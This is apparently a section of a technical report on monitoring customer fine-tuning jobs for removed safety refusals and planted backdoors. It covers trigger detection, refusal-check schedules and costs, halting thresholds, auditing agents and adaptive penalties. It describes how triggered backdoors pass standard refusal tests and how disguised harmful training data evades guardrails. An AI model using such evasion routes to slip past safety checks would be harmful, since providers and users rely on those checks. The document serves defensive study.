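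Adding a fourth group of references, trained on the trigger examples, raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Results ranged from 0.990 for Qwen to 0.563 for OLMo, which is little better than guessing. The fourth group required 24 extra reference runs per base model, and with only eight the AUROC was about 0.35. Those runs used the same trigger as the models under test, so a provider facing an unknown trigger should expect worse results. The new references also lowered the AUROC on newly written harmful data from 1.000 to 0.954.

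Refusal tests have the same weakness. A provider that tested one of these models without the trigger would see almost no harmful answers at any checkpoint, so it would have no reason to halt the job and no way to tell which earlier checkpoint was safe to roll back to. The prompts without the trigger seem to have been ordinary instructions, so this experiment didn't measure refusals directly, but Qi and colleagues found a similar gap with harmful requests. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a set of test prompts can reveal a backdoor only if it includes something close enough to the trigger. A provider can try likely trigger words, but a low rate of harmful answers on a standard test doesn't rule out a backdoor.

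Other researchers report much better detection from weights. Sun and colleagues found backdoors with 100 per cent accuracy on the same data set on which Bao and colleagues' version of PEFTGuard had an AUROC of 0.565. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) also report 100 per cent accuracy on three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 20 numbers to describe each LoRA adapter. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, simple measures of how much the weights changed separated backdoored adapters from clean ones perfectly. But in Bao and colleagues' experiment, a measure of size never did better than guessing.

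The conflict may come from how the researchers made the models. A detector can do very well on one collection of adapters but fail on another if it learns incidental differences in how the first collection's clean and backdoored adapters were trained. However, Sun and colleagues report that their detector recognized kinds of attack it had not been trained on. A provider would need to test any of these methods on jobs like its own customers' before relying on it.

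A provider can also watch for triggers after deployment. Zhong and Raghunathan take the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights and record how strongly normal prompts activate each one. Their method flags a new prompt if it falls outside the normal range in any direction. After n − 1 normal prompts, the next one has at most about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction, so with t directions the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions at their settings, so this limit falls to 1 per cent only after about 256,000 normal prompts. The actual false-alarm rates were below 1 per cent.

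In eight of nine set-ups, the method flagged at least 93 per cent of responses to prompts with a trigger. In the ninth it flagged 67 per cent, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in normal traffic. A provider using this method could often block the first prompt that used a backdoor, but would not find out during the fine-tuning job that the model had one.

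## What a monitoring schedule costs and when it should halt a job

Testing refusals twenty times during a job of 1,000 examples adds about a third to the compute. For a job with only ten examples, a single test can use more compute than the training. Frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If a rule wrongly halts a safe job in 1.5 per cent of tests, it could halt about a quarter of safe jobs over twenty tests. A provider can reduce both problems by often running a check that needs very little compute, and running a full test only when that check raises an alarm, but some deliberate attacks would pass the first check.

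### The compute cost of one schedule

The compute figures in this worked example are estimates. A model with N parameters performs about 2N arithmetic operations for each token it reads or writes. Training all the weights takes about 6N per token: 2N to make the prediction, 2N to carry the error back through the layers, and 2N to calculate the change to each weight. LoRA takes about 4N because it keeps the original weights fixed, which avoids nearly all of the last part.

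If the bicycle shop's 1,000 examples average 500 tokens each, three epochs come to 1.5 million tokens, and training takes 6,000,000N operations. One check consists of 100 harmful requests of 50 tokens, each with a 200-token answer. That makes 25,000 tokens and 50,000N operations, or 0.8 per cent of the training operations. If a judge model of the same size then reads every request and answer, the check takes twice as many operations, or 1.7 per cent. Twenty such checks, one every 37 or 38 steps, add 33 per cent to the training operations.

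A check costs the same whatever the size of the job, so the relative cost is highest for small jobs. The table shows each cost as a share of the training cost, for three epochs with a batch size of four.

| Training examples | Steps | One check | One check with a judge | Repeated checks with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 33% (twenty checks) |
| 100 | 75 | 8% | 17% | 333% (twenty checks) |
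| 10 | 9 | 83% | 167% | 1,500% (nine checks, one per step) |

The smallest jobs are also the ones in which a model can stop refusing harmful requests within a few steps. But the sums are small in absolute terms. Qi and colleagues paid less than $0.20 to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, so a provider could cover a few checks with a small minimum charge.

A check with a judge takes as much computation as 12.5 of the shop's training steps, so checking every k steps increases the job's computation by a fraction of 12.5/k. That is 5 per cent for a check every 250 steps and 25 per cent for one every 50.

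These figures depend heavily on the choice of judge. A phrase rule adds almost no overhead. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) had a judge model score each answer three times and kept the median. With a judge as large as the tuned model, scoring this way would raise the overhead of twenty checks to 67 per cent.

Schreiber and Goldstein used a demanding schedule in their study of emergent misalignment. At each checkpoint, the model completed 240 sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all 720 completions. If their training examples and completions had been as long as those in the worked example, eight checks would have added about 27 per cent to the training compute, not counting the judge's compute. Their completions were probably shorter, but a provider would also have to train and test a comparison model, like their secure-code copies, for each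 new kind of data.

Saving compute is a weak reason to test often. If halting an unsafe job saves half of its training compute on average, a schedule that adds 33 per cent to each job's compute breaks even only when two-thirds of jobs become unsafe. A schedule that adds 5 per cent breaks even at one job in ten. A better reason to test often is to find a safe checkpoint before the provider discards it.

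### Why a check takes longer than the operation count suggests

During training, the example replies already exist, so the chips can process all the tokens in a batch together. When a model generates an answer, each token depends on the ones before it, so the chips have to read all the model's weights from memory for every new token. Most of their arithmetic capacity is idle during these reads.

A safety check that needs only 0.8 per cent of a training job's operations could take as long as the entire job. Suppose a model has 8 billion parameters stored in two bytes each, or 16 billion bytes in total, and runs on a chip that can at best read 3 trillion bytes and perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 can do. At that peak speed, the operations for one check without a judge would take 0.4 seconds, and those for the whole training job 48 seconds. But the check generates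 20,000 answer tokens one after another, and the chip has to read the weights for each token, which takes about 5 milliseconds. The check therefore takes nearly two minutes. Training would run below the chip's peak speed and might also take about two minutes.

Generating all 100 answers in one batch avoids most of this delay, because each read of the weights then produces 100 tokens. The minimum falls to about one second, which is still more than double the estimate from the operation count. A real check would take longer because some answers run on after the rest have finished, and the system also has to load the checkpoint and start the judge.

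Measured times for checkpoint tests are hard to find. The 30-minute safety evaluation in OpenAI's billing guide is only an illustration.

### How many harmful answers should halt a job

Even a perfectly safe job will produce a few answers that the judge calls harmful. Suppose the normal rate is 2 per cent. The number of harmful answers X among 100 independent requests then follows a binomial distribution, and the chance of six or more is

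P(X ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ C(100, k) · 0.02ᵏ · 0.98¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5

This comes to about 1.5 per cent. If the true rate has risen to 10 per cent, the same rule catches it 94 per cent of the time. The table compares four thresholds.

| Halt at | False alarm per check | Safe jobs halted in 20 independent checks | Chance of catching a 5% rate | Chance of catching a 10% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
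| 5 harmful answers | 5.1% | 65% | 56% | 98% |
| 6 | 1.5% | 27% | 38% | 94% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 8% | 23% | 88% |
| 8 | 0.1% | 2% | 13% | 79% |

A threshold of six looks reasonable for one check, but over twenty checks it halts 27 per cent of safe jobs, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. A threshold of eight halts 2 per cent. It still catches a rate of 10 per cent most of the time, but usually misses a rise to 5 per cent.

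More requests would help distinguish a rate of 2 per cent from one of 5 per cent. The standard error of a measured rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of requests, so halving the error takes four times as many requests. At a rate of 2 per cent, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with 100 requests and 0.7 with 400.

All of these figures depend heavily on the normal rate. If harmless training raises that rate from 2 to 4 per cent, a threshold of six gives a false alarm in 21 per cent of checks and would halt almost every job within twenty checks. Some test sets have much higher normal rates. Tian and colleagues tested five open models on three sets of requests for harmful code, and before fine-tuning the models complied with between 8 and 84 per cent of the requests. A provider using those requests with the rule above would halt nearly every job at the first check.

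The provider has to measure the normal rate of harmful answers on its own test requests, preferably with models it has already tuned on harmless data. It needs a large sample, because two harmful answers in 100 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, while 200 in 10,000 narrow the range to 1.7 to 2.3 per cent.

### Why reusing the same requests changes the odds

The 27 per cent figure assumes that the twenty checks are independent. They are not independent if the provider sends the same 100 requests each time, because the model's weights change only slightly between nearby checkpoints. A borderline request that gets a harmful answer at step 100 will probably get one at step 150 too. The false alarms then recur in the same jobs, and the share of safe jobs halted is between 1.5 and 27 per cent.

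Reusing requests also makes later checks less useful, because a model that passed the first check by luck is likely to pass again. With fresh requests for each check, a model whose true rate is 10 per cent has a 6 per cent chance of passing one check and only a 0.3 per cent chance of passing two.

Similar requests within one list cause a different error. If ten of the 100 requests ask for similar malware, the model may refuse all ten or answer all ten. The binomial formula then understates how much the number of harmful answers varies, so a single check gives false alarms more than 1.5 per cent of the time.

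One solution is to draw 100 requests at random for each check from a fixed pool of several thousand. A provider could also run a fixed list of requests to see which ones the model has stopped refusing, and use the random draws to decide whether to halt the job.

### Confirming an alarm

The simplest protection against false alarms is to repeat the test. When a check finds at least six harmful answers, the provider pauses the job, draws 100 new requests, and halts only if it again finds at least six. A model with the normal rate of 2 per cent fails both tests about once in 4,000 checks, so over twenty checks the provider would halt 0.5 per cent of safe jobs. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent fails both tests 89 per cent of the time.

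A second test adds little work, because a safe job needs one only about once in 65 checks. But it has to use new requests, because repeating the old ones with the same settings would mostly reproduce the old answers. A second test also doesn't correct a wrong estimate of the normal rate. If the true rate in harmless jobs is 4 per cent, the two-test rule still halts about 60 per cent of them over twenty checks.

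### A sequential test with a fixed total error

A sequential test lets the provider look at the results as often as it likes while limiting the total chance of a false alarm. It keeps a running number E, which starts at 1 and grows as evidence of a problem accumulates. For a normal rate p₀ and a higher rate r that the provider wants to detect:

- after a harmful answer, multiply E by r / p₀;
- after a safe answer, multiply E by (1 − r) / (1 − p₀).

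With p₀ at 2 per cent and r at 10 per cent, a harmful answer multiplies E by 5 and a safe one by 0.918. If the true rate is 2 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1, so E does not grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. If the provider halts the job when E reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm over the whole job is therefore at most 5 per cent. More generally, a threshold of 1/α limits this chance to α. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same principle to test AI systems when an auditor may stop at any time.

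If the shop's first check finds six harmful answers, E rises to 5.2 and training continues. If the next check also finds six, E reaches 27 and the provider halts the job. Seven harmful answers in the first check would be enough to halt the job, because E would be 28.

The basic version reacts slowly to a late change. A normal check with two harmful answers multiplies E by about 0.006. After ten such checks, E is so small that even a severe loss of refusals might not raise it to 20 in time. The provider can fix this by starting a separate E at each of the twenty checks and halting when their average reaches 20, counting any E that has not started as 1. It would then halt after nine harmful answers in one check or about 14 across two consecutive checks. A model that suddenly reached a rate of 10 per cent would meet the first condition 68 per cent of the time and the second 94 per cent.

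For a sudden jump to 10 per cent, the confirming test does about as well as a sequential test and is easier to run. A sequential test is more useful when the provider wants to stop partway through a check or doesn't know what rate to expect. A provider that doesn't know the rate can combine several values of r. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an alarm that spreads equal weight over a grid of possible higher rates.

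The proof for that alarm holds even if the results aren't independent, as long as the chance of another harmful answer, given everything seen so far, never exceeds the normal rate. Drawing requests at random from a pool can meet this condition, but reusing the same list doesn't, because a request that has already produced a harmful answer is far more than 2 per cent likely to produce another.

The guarantee is also weaker if the provider has only estimated the normal rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes the same problem for a related method, whose guarantee holds only with high probability when a calibration sample replaces the exact distributions. Setting p₀ slightly above the estimate, say at 3 per cent, gives some protection but makes small rises harder to detect.

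Repeated checks can cause many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on telling whether the model or the judge in an evaluation system has changed, compared a sequential test with an ordinary significance test recalculated as results came in. On two data sets with no change, the ordinary test gave a false alarm in 75 and 67 per cent of runs, and the sequential test in about 3 per cent. The sequential test still found 83 to 100 per cent of the real changes.

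These tests looked for changes in the judge, which a provider also needs to rule out. The provider can do this by giving the judge a few old answers with known labels at every check and seeing whether it has started to label them differently.

### The probability that an answer opens with a refusal

Much of the compute for a full check goes to generating and judging 200-token answers. Many refusals begin in the same few ways, so a provider can instead measure how likely the model is to start its reply with one of them. According to *SDialog* (2025), a software toolkit for building and testing chat systems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the word "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token of its reply to harmful requests. For harmless requests, the most likely first word was "Here", at 0.26.

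*GradShield* (2026) describes how these first words change when fine-tuning removes refusals. In three models, "I" was initially the most likely first word of the reply to nearly all harmful requests, and "Sure" replaced it as training went on. The paper uses the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words as a measure of safety that takes little compute.

Tian and colleagues used a fuller measure, the refusal-opening probability. They collected 22 common openings and added up the probabilities that the model would begin with each:

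O(x) = Σ p(openingⱼ | x)

Here x is a harmful request. In the five models, the probability was between 0.52 and 0.92 before fine-tuning and between 0.03 and 0.07 after 600 steps on 300 harmful examples. These ranges are far enough apart that even a small set of requests would distinguish the original models from the fine-tuned ones. The measurements don't show how early the probability fell, or how it changes when a customer's data is harmless.

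The first-word version takes very little compute because the model only processes the requests. In the worked example, each check of 100 requests of 50 tokens takes 10,000N operations, or 0.17 per cent of training compute, and twenty checks take 3.3 per cent. Scoring 22 openings of five tokens each would raise the total for twenty checks to about 11 per cent, if the system processes each request once and reuses the result. Neither version generates text token by token, so the extra machine time should also be small.

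Like a rise in the refusal loss R, a low refusal-opening probability can be a false alarm, because the model may have learned to decline in the customer's style. The risk is smaller with the opening probability, because it covers 22 openings and doesn't depend on how the refusal ends.

A high probability is less reassuring still. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful programming data and grouped 110 harmful requests by their refusal-opening probability:

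| Refusal-opening probability | Requests | Began with a refusal, then gave harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 (90%) |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 (76%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 (69%) |

A provider that looked only at the openings would have seen probabilities above 0.6 for 100 of the 110 requests and might have let the job continue, but the model gave harmful content in reply to 74 of those 100. A low probability is a good reason to run a full check, but a provider shouldn't skip all full checks just because the probabilities are high.

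### Cheap checks inside the model

A provider can also read the model's hidden states, which again avoids generating answers, but it has to choose what to look for. Tian and colleagues studied models that complied with at least 97 per cent of harmful requests after harmful training. They could still use the models' hidden states to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. A detector that only recognizes harmful requests would therefore not show that the models had stopped refusing them.

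*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tracked seven directions in a model's hidden states, each linked to a trait such as honesty, harmlessness or power-seeking. At each checkpoint, the model read 115 neutral prompts, and the researchers measured how far its average hidden state had moved along each direction. A small statistical model then used these seven measurements to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The monitor raised an alarm if the predicted rate was above 6 per cent.

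They tested the monitor on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using data sets that were new to it. It missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8 per cent) and raised a false alarm at five of the 251 safe ones (2.0 per cent). All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. An alarm based on training loss missed 47 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised a false alarm at 16 per cent of the safe ones.

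The monitor gave advance warning in only four of 24 runs that became dangerous. The alarm came at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold in 16 runs, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore suggest using the monitor to decide when to run a full behavioural test. If its prompts averaged 50 tokens, twenty readings would add about 4 per cent to the worked example. With false alarms at 2 per cent of checkpoints, a safe job would need 0.4 full tests on average, adding another 0.7 per cent. The total is less than a sixth of what twenty full tests would add.

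The monitor saves work only after extensive preparation. The researchers trained 12 runs for each base model and tested the behaviour of 13 checkpoints in each, or 156 full tests per model. These runs can be reused for many later jobs, like TRACE's reference models, but the monitor doesn't transfer reliably. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a version prepared on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint. When the monitor was prepared again on that model, it missed 16 per cent. It also missed about 22 per cent when jobs trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it never raised an alarm for models that were already misaligned at the start.

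This monitor looks for emergent misalignment, so a provider would still need something like the refusal-opening probability to watch for lost refusals.

Small detectors that read the hidden states a model produces while answering could also replace the judge in a full check. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) compared such detectors with separate models that read the finished text. The detectors were competitive in accuracy and added much less computation. In the worked example, using them would cut the cost of a full check roughly in half. However, the paper studied monitoring answers, not training, and fine-tuning may change the hidden states enough to require new detectors.

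### An agent that audits the job

Some attacks leave a model's ordinary answers almost unchanged, so checks that use little compute and standard refusal tests both miss them. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, with access to the customer's training file and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent could read individual examples, ask another model to summarize the whole file, send the same question to the original and tuned models, and run short programs. It could also give the tuned model 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, and adapt them to patterns it had found in the training file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

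The researchers fine-tuned eight harmful and five harmless versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, and audited each one 20 times. The training data for the harmful versions concealed its purpose. Some files disguised harmful text, some mixed a little of it into harmless examples, and some trained the model to behave badly only in response to particular prompts. The table shows the share of harmful jobs the agent detected at three false-alarm rates.

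| Tools available to the agent | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard harmful requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training file only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training file and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted harmful requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All of these, plus file summaries and programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

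Letting the agent adapt the harmful requests made the largest difference. If an agent noticed an unusual instruction in the training file that a standard test would never have included, it could test whether the model became harmful when given that instruction.

The 56.2 per cent figure is uncertain because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means a single audit. The true rate could be as high as about 5 per cent, and the five harmless models can't represent all of a provider's customers. When the researchers allowed no false alarms, the figure fell to 6.2 per cent, so it depends heavily on one or two scores.

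Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. After one harmless job trained a model on Kashmiri text, the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers weren't very helpful or coherent. If a monitor is meant to detect lost safety regardless of the customer's intentions, it should flag such a model.

An audit that used only the training file and questions to both models took about 24 turns and several minutes. It cost approximately $1, less than 1 per cent of the $120 the researchers paid OpenAI for an average fine-tuning job. This version detected 20.3 per cent of harmful jobs. The version that detected 56.2 per cent took longer and cost more, but the researchers don't say by how much.

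They also ran ten of the cheaper audits on each job and had another agent review them and investigate further. This detected 49.4 per cent of harmful jobs with no false alarms. At the usual $1 per audit, it would cost at least $10 per job. In a single audit with the cheaper tools, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6 per cent at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, slightly less than Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025, and a stronger one might do better.

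### Auditing after a cheap alarm

Egler and colleagues audited finished models, but their agent could examine any checkpoint it can query. A provider could pause a job when a cheap check raises an alarm, run the audit for a few minutes, and decide whether to resume. With a threshold of six harmful answers, up to 27 per cent of safe jobs would need an audit. At $1 per audit, that would cost at most $0.27 per safe job on average.

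A confirmed rise in harmful answers should halt the job even if the audit gives a low risk score. If the check catches 94 per cent of unsafe jobs and the audit catches 56 per cent, halting only when both find a problem would catch only about 53 per cent, assuming their errors are independent. The audit is more useful for deciding what to do next, because the agent can often tell whether the customer was trying to remove the safeguards or the training had weakened them by accident.

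A provider that runs the audit only after a cheap check raises an alarm will also miss many of the jobs for which the agent is most useful. A model that becomes harmful only in response to particular prompts may pass every standard check, so the provider would never start the audit. For jobs that cost around $120, a provider could afford to run the $1 audit on every finished model. For a $0.20 job, the audit would cost at least five times as much as the training, but the training file might contain only ten examples, few enough for a person to read.

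## Adjusting a run instead of halting it

A provider can also let a job finish but limit what the model learns from risky examples. *Learning to Stay Safe* (Goel, Maji and Mazumder, 2026) describes a method that estimates risk throughout training and holds the model closer to its original behaviour when the risk is high. In the paper's tests, the method preserved most refusals when the training data was openly harmful. It was much less effective for models trained on "obedient agent" examples, which look harmless, so a provider using it would still need to test checkpoints.

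### Two ways to estimate risk

One estimate comes from a small classifier that uses the original model's hidden states. When the model has read a request but not yet begun to answer, these states indicate fairly reliably whether the request is harmful. Goel and colleagues trained the classifier on about 11,000 examples, nearly half of them harmful. Such classifiers had an AUROC above 0.9. The most informative layer varied between models, so the method combines scores from several layers into one risk estimate, s, between 0 and 1.

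The original model doesn't change during the job, and the classifier's only input is the request. An example's score therefore stays the same throughout the job and doesn't depend on its answer. A harmful request paired with a refusal would get a high score, while an innocent question paired with risky financial advice would probably get a low one.

The other estimate comes from a judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, which gives a harm score j from 1 to 5 on Qi and colleagues' scale. The method converts this to s = (j − 1) / 4.

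Goel and colleagues don't make clear exactly what the judge scores. In one place they say it scores the training examples, and in another they say it scores answers that the original and partly trained models write just before each update. They also say the scores are computed once, in advance. Only fresh answers from the partly trained model could show that the model itself had changed.

### The training objective

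The method minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

total loss = α · L + β · K

L is the ordinary training loss on the customer's example answers. K is a penalty for departing from the original model, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each position in an answer, it compares the two models' probabilities for the next word:

K = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / p₀(v)]

The sum is over every possible next word v, where p(v) is the partly trained model's probability for v and p₀(v) is the original model's. K is zero when the two models agree, and it grows when the partly trained model gives high probability to words that the original would rarely have used.

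The risk estimate sets the weights:

β = 0.1 + 0.8s

α = 1 − β

The training loss counts nine times as much as the penalty at s = 0, and one ninth as much at s = 1.

### One low-risk and one high-risk batch

Suppose the bicycle shop's replies all begin with "Hey", an opening the original model used 5 per cent of the time. Training has raised that to 30 per cent. In a separate job, a customer's file pairs harmful requests with answers that begin with "Sure", and the probability of that opening has also risen from 5 to 30 per cent. If each model has only one alternative opening, L is 1.20 and K is 0.32 in both jobs.

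Training changes the opening's log-odds, log [p / (1 − p)], which are −0.85 at 30 per cent and −2.94 at 5 per cent. The training loss pushes them up with a force of 1 − p = 0.70. The penalty pulls them down with a force of p(1 − p) times the distance from the original log-odds, or 0.21 × 2.10 = 0.44. With a learning rate of 1 and the simplest kind of update, the two jobs now diverge:

| | Shop's batch | Harmful batch |
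|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 1 | 5 |
| Risk estimate s | 0 | 1 |
| Weights α and β | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Push towards the example | 0.63 | 0.07 |
| Pull towards the original model | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Change in log-odds | +0.59 | −0.33 |
| Probability of the opening afterwards | 44% | 24% |

Plain fine-tuning would have raised the probability of "Sure" to 46 per cent in both jobs, so the shop loses very little. The harmful job moves back towards refusing. If the judge had wrongly given the harmful batch a score of 1, the probability would have risen to 44 per cent, almost as high as with no penalty.

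The penalty limits the change but does not prevent it. The two models are identical at the start of a job, so the penalty has no effect then and the method only shrinks the push. In this example, repeated training on the harmful batch would level off with "Sure" at about 12 per cent, more than double the original figure.

A few harmful examples in a harmless file are harder to handle. If the method averaged risk over a batch of eight, one harmful example scoring 1 and seven harmless ones scoring 0 would raise β only from 0.1 to 0.2. Goel and colleagues also include an optional running average of s, which makes training steadier but would further reduce the effect of an isolated high score.

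### Results on harmful and mixed data

Goel and colleagues tested their method on five open models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model for 20 epochs with a batch size of eight, mostly using LoRA. They measured attack success rate as the share of answers that a judge model classified as harmful on HEx-PHI, a 300-request version of Qi and colleagues' test set. They compared their method with plain fine-tuning and with constrained fine-tuning, an existing method whose limits on changes to the model do not depend on the risk.

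The table gives averages over the five models. The middle row also averages over five mixtures of Alpaca and harmful data, in which 1 to 9 per cent of the examples are harmful.

| Training data | ASR before training | Plain | Constrained | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 harmful examples | 3.9% | 96.9% | 8.8% | 5.4% |
| Alpaca with some harmful examples | – | 83.2% | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| 100 "obedient agent" examples | 2.0% | 17.1% | 10.5% | 8.8% |

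On harmful data, the adaptive method prevented nearly all of the damage. But the 300 harmful training examples and the test requests both came from HEx-PHI, which has only 300 requests, so the models were probably tested on requests they had trained on. This overlap would favour the method, because the penalty directly discourages new answers to those requests.

Adapting the penalty made almost no difference when every example was harmful. A constant β of 0.9 gave an ASR of 9.3 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B and 6.7 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, compared with 9.1 and 6.7 per cent for the adaptive method. This is expected, because a working risk estimator should rate every batch as dangerous and keep β near 0.9. The choice of estimator also hardly mattered. The judge and the classifier gave ASRs within about 0.3 percentage points of each other on every model.

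Adapting the penalty is meant to let the model learn more from harmless data. In the mixed jobs, GPT-4 chose the tuned model's answers to Alpaca questions over reference answers 71 per cent of the time on average after plain fine-tuning, 69 per cent with the adaptive method and 68 per cent with constrained fine-tuning. The adaptive method recovered only about a third of the small loss in task performance from constrained fine-tuning. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not fully explain the Alpaca results, and suggest that the measure may be too coarse.

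The adaptive method's safety advantage over constrained fine-tuning on mixed data is also uncertain. In 14 of the 15 comparisons on the two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, its ASR is lower by exactly 4.00 percentage points. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such a regular gap, so the published figures may contain an error. Such an error is less likely to account for the much larger gap between either method and plain fine-tuning.

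The method may be less sensitive to training settings than constrained fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on harmful data at four learning rates, from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁴, the method kept the attack success rate low throughout, while constrained fine-tuning became much less safe at the higher rates. This would help providers that let customers choose the learning rate, which Kim and colleagues found can greatly affect safety.

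### Added training cost

The penalty requires the original model's word probabilities for every answer in the training file. In the bicycle shop's job of 1,000 examples and three epochs, recalculating them at every step would add about 50 per cent to the training compute. The original model never changes, so the provider can calculate the probabilities once and store them, which adds about 17 per cent.

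Storing them takes a lot of memory because there is a number for every word in the vocabulary at every position. Goel and colleagues estimate about 74 gigabytes for 300 examples of 2,048 tokens with a vocabulary of 32,000. The shop's file has fewer tokens, but with a vocabulary of 128,000, as in Llama 3, it would need about 256 gigabytes at the same precision.

The classifier adds almost no compute to this, since it can use hidden states from the same pass through the file. A judge as large as the tuned model adds another 17 per cent if it scores each training example once. If the partly trained model has to write a 200-token answer for every example in every epoch, generating and judging those answers adds about 50 per cent, which is more than running the full refusal test twenty times would add. Neither estimator adds any compute once the customer is using the model.

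### When to adjust and when to halt

Adjusting is most attractive when a customer has included a few harmful examples by mistake. In the mixed jobs, plain fine-tuning produced models that answered between 63 and 95 per cent of harmful requests. Halting those jobs would have left the customers with nothing, or with an early checkpoint. With the adaptive method, every model finished training and answered between 1 and 9 per cent of harmful requests, and most of the improvement on Alpaca questions remained.

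An exaggerated risk estimate also does less harm than a mistaken halt, because it only slows learning on some batches instead of ending a safe job. The harm could still be substantial for a customer whose harmless questions look dangerous, such as one training a model on computer security. If the classifier rated most of the file as risky, the customer would pay for a full job and get a model that had learned little.

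When the whole file is harmful, there is much less reason to finish the run. The 300-example job takes 760 steps, and its best possible outcome is a model that behaves much like the original. A provider could stop after the first epoch and save 95 per cent of the training compute. It could base that decision on the risk estimate that the method already calculates throughout the run, and a high average over an epoch could trigger a human review of the file. Without such a rule, someone trying to remove the safeguards could keep submitting new files until one got a low risk estimate.

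In the "obedient agent" runs, where the data doesn't look risky, Qwen2.5-7B's ASR rose from 3.4 to 16.0 per cent with the adaptive method, compared with 22.8 per cent under plain fine-tuning. On Llama-3.2-3B, the adaptive method did worse than constrained fine-tuning, with an ASR of 3.5 per cent against 1.0. Low estimates of risk are the likely cause, though the researchers do not publish them for these runs.

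A refusal test would probably have caught the Qwen model, since the model would have given about 16 harmful answers to 100 harmful requests instead of three or four. The training-time estimate would not have alerted the provider. The two approaches therefore work better together, because the penalty limits the damage from recognizable harmful examples and checkpoint tests catch what it misses.

Goel and colleagues argue mathematically that the method tolerates imperfect risk estimates. Under their assumptions, the resulting loss in performance is at most proportional to the average error in s. But the average error can be small even when the estimator fails badly. If 1 per cent of a file is harmful and the estimator gives all of those examples a risk of 0 instead of 1, the average error is only 0.01. The penalty would then stay at its minimum for the whole job, and plain fine-tuning with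 that share of harmful data led to ASRs of 70 to 93 per cent.

### Scoring parts of each training answer

A single training answer can contain both safe and harmful text. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, therefore adjust the penalty within each answer, an approach they call dynamic safety shaping. A guardrail model, meaning a safety classifier such as Llama Guard, processes the request and a growing portion of the example answer. After each chunk, the method records the probability V that the guardrail assigns to "safe" rather than "unsafe". The loss for the chunk is then

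V · L + (1 − V) · λ · K

where λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. In one example, an answer begins with a refusal, turns to instructions for attacking a database, and ends with another refusal. V rises, drops sharply and rises again, so the model learns mainly from the two refusals.

Scoring chunks separately helps when someone has disguised a harmful answer. Peng and colleagues first tried removing every example that the guardrail flagged when it judged the example as a whole. The guardrail Granite Guardian missed 3 per cent of the examples in a purely harmful file, and a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on what remained had a safety score of 79 per cent on AdvBench. Adding a misleading ending to every answer raised the share of missed examples to 34 per cent and cut the safety score to 15 per cent. The chunk scores stayed near zero until that ending, so a method that used them could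 still restrain learning from the harmful part.

The safety score V measures the customer's data, not the model being trained. Given the same request and example answer, the guardrail produces the same V at step 1 and step 750, even if the model has stopped refusing harmful requests in between. On GSM8K, a set of harmless school mathematics problems, V stayed near 1 throughout the answers, so training was almost the same as plain fine-tuning. If harmless data like this weakened refusals, as it did in Asif and Amiri's experiments, V would not show it, and the provider could detect it only by testing the model with harmful requests.

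## Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A rollback works well when a model learns the customer's task before its refusals weaken much. In an experiment that followed three open models over twenty epochs, early checkpoints of two database-coding models kept nearly all of their task performance but answered more than a quarter of harmful requests. When the training data was harmful, every fine-tuned checkpoint tested was unsafe, so a provider could only have gone back to the original model. Repairing the finished model often preserves more task performance than a rollback does, but the repaired model must be tested separately.

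### Twenty epochs on three kinds of data

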